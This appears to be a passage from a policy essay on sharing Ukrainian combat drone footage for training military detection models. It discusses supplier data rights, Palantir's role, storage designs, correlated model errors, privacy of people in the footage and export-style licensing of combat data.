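Steckler and Winter-Levy see this control mainly as a source of bargaining power. The ministry can change or withdraw permission, and a partner that leaves stops receiving new footage. An ally therefore depends on good relations with Kyiv to keep a detector up to date. An ally that relies on Ukrainian footage would be wise to keep collecting some of its own.

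However, excluding outsiders is difficult. Enabled Intelligence is offering half a million hours of Ukrainian footage to government and commercial customers, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). Herranz notes that when DefenseScoop asked where the footage came from, the company did not say. A buyer who does not know the source will struggle to judge which sectors and dates are missing.

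### What governments can get from their own suppliers

Kot and colleagues reviewed the published policies of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, New Zealand, Spain, Britain, the United States and NATO. Most of these policies are meant to get information to commanders quickly and let allied systems exchange it. Only Germany, Britain and the United States had published rules that give them some control over battlefield data, and only the United States had a policy of using the data to develop AI.

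Germany's rules cover only the future combat aircraft it is developing with France and Spain, and they require contractors to supply operational data through a central platform. Britain requires contractors to share data from their testing, including drone tests, but does not say whether anyone may use the data to develop new AI. The British ministry has admitted that suppliers and other outside parties hold much of its data, which makes the data difficult to access or update without paying.

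The Pentagon has told its staff since 2021 to share data as widely as possible, but it often cannot get data from its suppliers' systems. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2024 that this affects both systems the department subscribes to and systems it develops jointly with companies. One cause is that contracts do not consistently require suppliers to provide a software interface for extracting the data. Another is that the government's legal rights to technical data usually depend on who paid for development. Those rights are unlimited if the government paid for everything, but can be much narrower if the company contributed.

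Kot and colleagues conclude that the American approach falls short because companies hand over data and get no clear advantage in return. The Board's findings suggest writing access to the data into every contract, which is simpler than rewarding companies for their data but addresses a different problem. A contract clause can give the Pentagon the footage from a drone it is about to buy, but it is little help with older contracts or with a company that would rather lose the Pentagon's business than give up its data.

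The review is the most systematic evidence in the paper, but it covers only what governments had published. It would miss any secret agreements with suppliers in countries that have no published policy, and it does not show whether governments enforce their policies, even detailed ones.

### Property, cost and secrecy

Suppliers have reason to resist a shared pool. A company that has spent years recording and labelling footage would lose its lead if the ministry gave the footage to competitors, and might invest less next time. Kot and colleagues reply that the ministry would pay for collection and curation, and that every member would gain from the others' data.

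That reply is more convincing for small companies than for large ones. A start-up that contributes 1% of the pool gets 99 frames for every frame it gives, while a supplier that contributes 60% gets only two frames for every three it gives and helps its competitors catch up. The companies with the most footage therefore have the least reason to join. A ministry could pay them, or let them withhold new footage for, say, six months, though by then the footage may lack the enemy's newest armour. It could also let companies keep their models and code, which are often more valuable than the footage and labels, because it needs only the latter.

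The paper says the ministry's costs would be substantial but that later benefits would outweigh them, though it estimates neither. For scale, Herranz reports that in 2025 the US agency that analyses satellite imagery awarded Enabled Intelligence a data-labelling contract worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years. If the agency spends the full amount over seven years, that is about $100 million a year, which few defence ministries could afford for labelling alone.

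Secrecy rules would slow down even a well-funded club. Parts of the Pentagon often need permission from a disclosure officer and from the data's owner each time they share something with an ally. If permission takes three months, a model that depends on the data starts three months behind the enemy. Where secret systems have no cloud connection, staff must move files by hand. Britain's defence ministry said in 2024 that it had too many separate secret cloud systems and wanted to move to a single provider.

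### Palantir in Ukraine

Much of the argument about private control concerns Palantir. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, visited Kyiv in June 2022, and the company at first worked there without charge. Its software now helps Ukraine combine satellite, drone and other intelligence and plan long-range strikes, according to The Insider's *General AI*. Palantir also helped create the Brave1 Dataroom, where by May 2026 more than 100 companies were training over 80 models to detect and intercept aerial targets.

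In *New Model Army* (Wagstaff, 2023), Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Washington research centre CSET, called Palantir's service "invaluable". Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, described cooperation with such partners as "win-win" because they can train models on real combat data and Ukraine gets autonomous systems sooner.

The closest available evidence of results is The Insider's report that Ukraine raised its interception rate for Shahed drones from 83% to 91% in six months. At those rates, 90 of every 1,000 Shaheds would get through instead of 170. But Ukraine was also building more interceptors and reorganising its air defence, and nobody has published how much of the gain came from models trained in the Dataroom or from Palantir's software.

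Critics ask what Palantir gets in return for working free of charge. Ingvild Bode, who studies military AI, said in an article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2023) that the value of the data would "absolutely" be one reason. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that Palantir built its products around speed, flexibility and returns to investors, not a state's security needs. Matthew Ford of the Swedish Defence University asked where such technology goes next and who will control it. Sampson argues in *The Algorithmic Bargain* that the company is structurally embedded in Ukraine's military AI and that its role is partly opaque.

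Public evidence supports the worry that Ukraine depends on Palantir more than the suspicion that Palantir has taken its data. Herranz found no public evidence that the company owns the footage in Enabled Intelligence's library or has reused it in civilian products. Karp claimed in 2023 that Palantir was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, but by May 2026 he said that Ukrainians had built much of the system themselves. Avengers Labs comes from the ministry's own Delta team, so Ukraine would keep that collection if it fell out with Palantir. The ministry could test its dependence by checking whether it could move the Dataroom's frames, labels and access records to another supplier's software within a few weeks.

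### Where to store the data

Kot and colleagues compare four ways to organise a large collection:

| Design | How it works | Quality | Scale | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | Staff convert data to a fixed format before storing them centrally | High, because staff can reject errors on entry | Costly, and poorly suited to video and other unstructured data | Staff can remove secrets on entry |
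| Lake | One central store accepts raw data, and users organise them later | Uneven, with a risk of a disorganised "data swamp" | High | One breach can expose data of every sensitivity |
| Fabric | Software and a shared catalogue connect existing stores | Depends on the stores, but the catalogue helps users trace origins | High | Each store can keep its own controls |
| Mesh | Each team curates its own data and publishes them under common rules | High if every team does the work | High | A breach of one store exposes only part of the data |

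The paper recommends a federated design, in which common rules apply everywhere but the data stay with the teams that know them best. It favours a mesh, though it acknowledges that experts do not yet agree on how to define a fabric or a mesh. The US defence department is testing the mesh approach, but the paper gives no results.

The argument about quality is plausible because a drone unit knows which camera it used and whether the lens was dirty, and a central office may not. But units at the front have little time to curate data. The paper would also treat each team's data as authoritative in its own area, which doesn't settle what happens when a drone team and a satellite team label the same vehicle differently. These disagreements are among the best clues that a label is wrong, so the common rules should require teams to report them.

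Whether splitting battlefield data across several stores makes it more secure depends on what the enemy wants. Suppose a central store has a 2% chance of a breach each year. If ten separate stores each hold a tenth of the data and have the same 2% chance, the expected loss is unchanged and losing everything at once becomes very unlikely, but the chance of at least one breach rises to about 18%. Splitting the data therefore helps against a spy who wants the whole archive, but makes it easier for an intruder to plant a few hundred poisoned frames, since that requires entering only one store.

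With federated storage, developers also need a way to train on data held by separate teams. They can either copy frames from each team into one place, which recreates the central store for that project, or run the training program on each store in turn, which works well only if the labels match across stores.

Ukraine's experience does not support the mesh either. The paper itself cites a description of Delta as a national data lake, and Avengers Labs is a labelled collection under one ministry, drawn mostly from Delta. This suggests a compromise in which units store raw footage under common rules and a central team curates the much smaller share that developers train on. The Pentagon could help settle the matter by publishing how long developers wait for usable frames under each design, and how often two teams' labels disagree.

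### One pool, the same blind spots

If every supplier trains on one pool, their models may all fail on the same vehicles. Kot and colleagues come closest to this objection when they discuss coalitions. Allies can classify combatants differently, and their labels may reflect those differences. Unless each country records how it made its decisions, a shared dataset would contain a hidden bias that every model trained on it could inherit.

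Whether a shared pool helps depends on how armies use the models. Suppose two allies search the same sector with detectors trained on separate data, and each misses 20% of vehicles. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same vehicle 4% of the time. Now suppose pooling the data cuts each detector's misses to 12%, but both miss the same vehicles. A drone working alone misses fewer vehicles than before, but the share that escapes both allies rises from 4% to 12%. With a shared pool, an enemy who finds one disguise that works would also defeat every supplier's product.

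Real cases will fall between these extremes, because companies choose different frames, networks and training methods. About 30 Ukrainian companies train models on Avengers Labs, so the ministry could measure now how much their models' errors overlap. It would run the models on the same later footage and publish the share of vehicles that all of them miss.

If compulsory tests use frames from the same pool, every supplier could pass with a model that misses the vehicles the pool's annotators overlooked, because the test labels would omit them too. A ministry that runs a club should therefore keep some test footage from another source, labelled by a different team, and let suppliers keep private data.

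### Training on footage that developers cannot see

Ukraine lets companies train on the footage but not take it away, which protects its soldiers. United24 Media reports that major firms audit the platform's security every year. But these audits do not check whether the labels are right, and a developer who sees only scores has to guess why a model failed.

Letting developers view a small sample under supervision would restore much of what they lose when the archive is closed. Suppose a model misses 1,000 labelled vehicles in a test. If an engineer examines 100 of them at random and finds that 40 have wrong labels, the share among all 1,000 is probably between 30% and 50%. The engineer then knows that fixing labels matters about as much as improving the network. The ministry could let vetted engineers do this in a secure room, or have its own staff examine the sample and report why the model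 missed the vehicles. Either option would expose a few hundred frames and keep the rest of the archive closed.

The rule also protects less than it seems to, because the finished model leaves. Herranz warns that a model's weights, and synthetic images generated from the model, can carry information from the footage. A detailed test report can also reveal which vehicles the sensors detect and where the sensors fail. If Russia obtained such a model, its crews could test camouflage against it.

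### The people in the footage

Combat footage shows soldiers, drivers and passers-by, some of them in the last seconds of their lives. Kramer (2026), in *Ukraine to Make Drone Videos Available for Training A.I. Models*, notes that the use of videos of drones targeting people has raised ethical concerns. CEPA responds to wider doubts about autonomous weapons by arguing for firm rules while armies field the technology, rather than for stopping the initiative.

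Consent is of little use as a standard for collecting battlefield data, because a civilian watched by a reconnaissance drone has no way to refuse and a soldier under attack would certainly refuse. Herranz therefore proposes judging collection by the laws of war, and judging later storage and reuse by whether they have a limited purpose, involve no more data than necessary and leave someone accountable.

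European data-protection law allows exceptions for defence, but each use needs its own test of necessity and proportionality, according to CIGI. The EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems but applies once somebody uses them for policing or another civilian purpose. EU law does not directly govern Britain's pilot with fibre-optic sensors, but the distinction still matters there because officials have mentioned airports, prisons and railways as later sites. Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, doubts that Ukrainian data would improve these sensors, though he expects it to be useful elsewhere, especially against drone attacks (Qubit's *Ukrán háborús adatokat vásárol a brit védelmi minisztérium* (2026)). If he is right, the project takes on the privacy risk for little gain in reliability.

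Privacy measures can also affect robustness. If anonymisation removes the place and date of each clip, developers cannot hold back one sector or month for testing. Replacing the place and date with code numbers would hide the location but still let developers separate the clips by sector or month. Deleting footage early protects the people in it but may discard footage of last winter's snow, so a ministry might keep frames of empty vehicles for longer than frames of people.

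Some clips may also be evidence of a war crime or help to identify the dead. Preparing footage for training often means cropping it and removing its metadata. Herranz recommends keeping an untouched original and training on a copy. The original would also let annotators correct labels later.

### Controlling data as states control weapons

No authority yet regulates the trade in this footage, according to MIT Technology Review's *戦場映像がAI訓練に、ウクライナ戦争が生んだ「新たな金脈」* (2026), the Japanese edition of an article by Cory Alpert. States could treat transfers of combat data like transfers of weapons. The exporting state would license each deal, name the user and the permitted purpose, and forbid the buyer from passing the data on without approval.

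Ukraine already does part of this through export controls that cover military products companies develop with its data. Enforcing such limits abroad is harder. Inspectors can count missiles in a depot, but a physical count won't reveal that a company has copied a model or used it to train a second model that contains none of the original frames. Herranz suggests a register of which models learned from which conflict data, with licence terms that also bind any model derived from them. Armies could use the same register to trace models trained on poisoned or mislabelled frames.

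Licensing everything strictly would slow the exchange of data that threaten nobody's privacy, such as records of how a thermal camera performs in fog. A state could release such data fairly freely and reserve full weapons-style controls for footage of people and for models that select targets.
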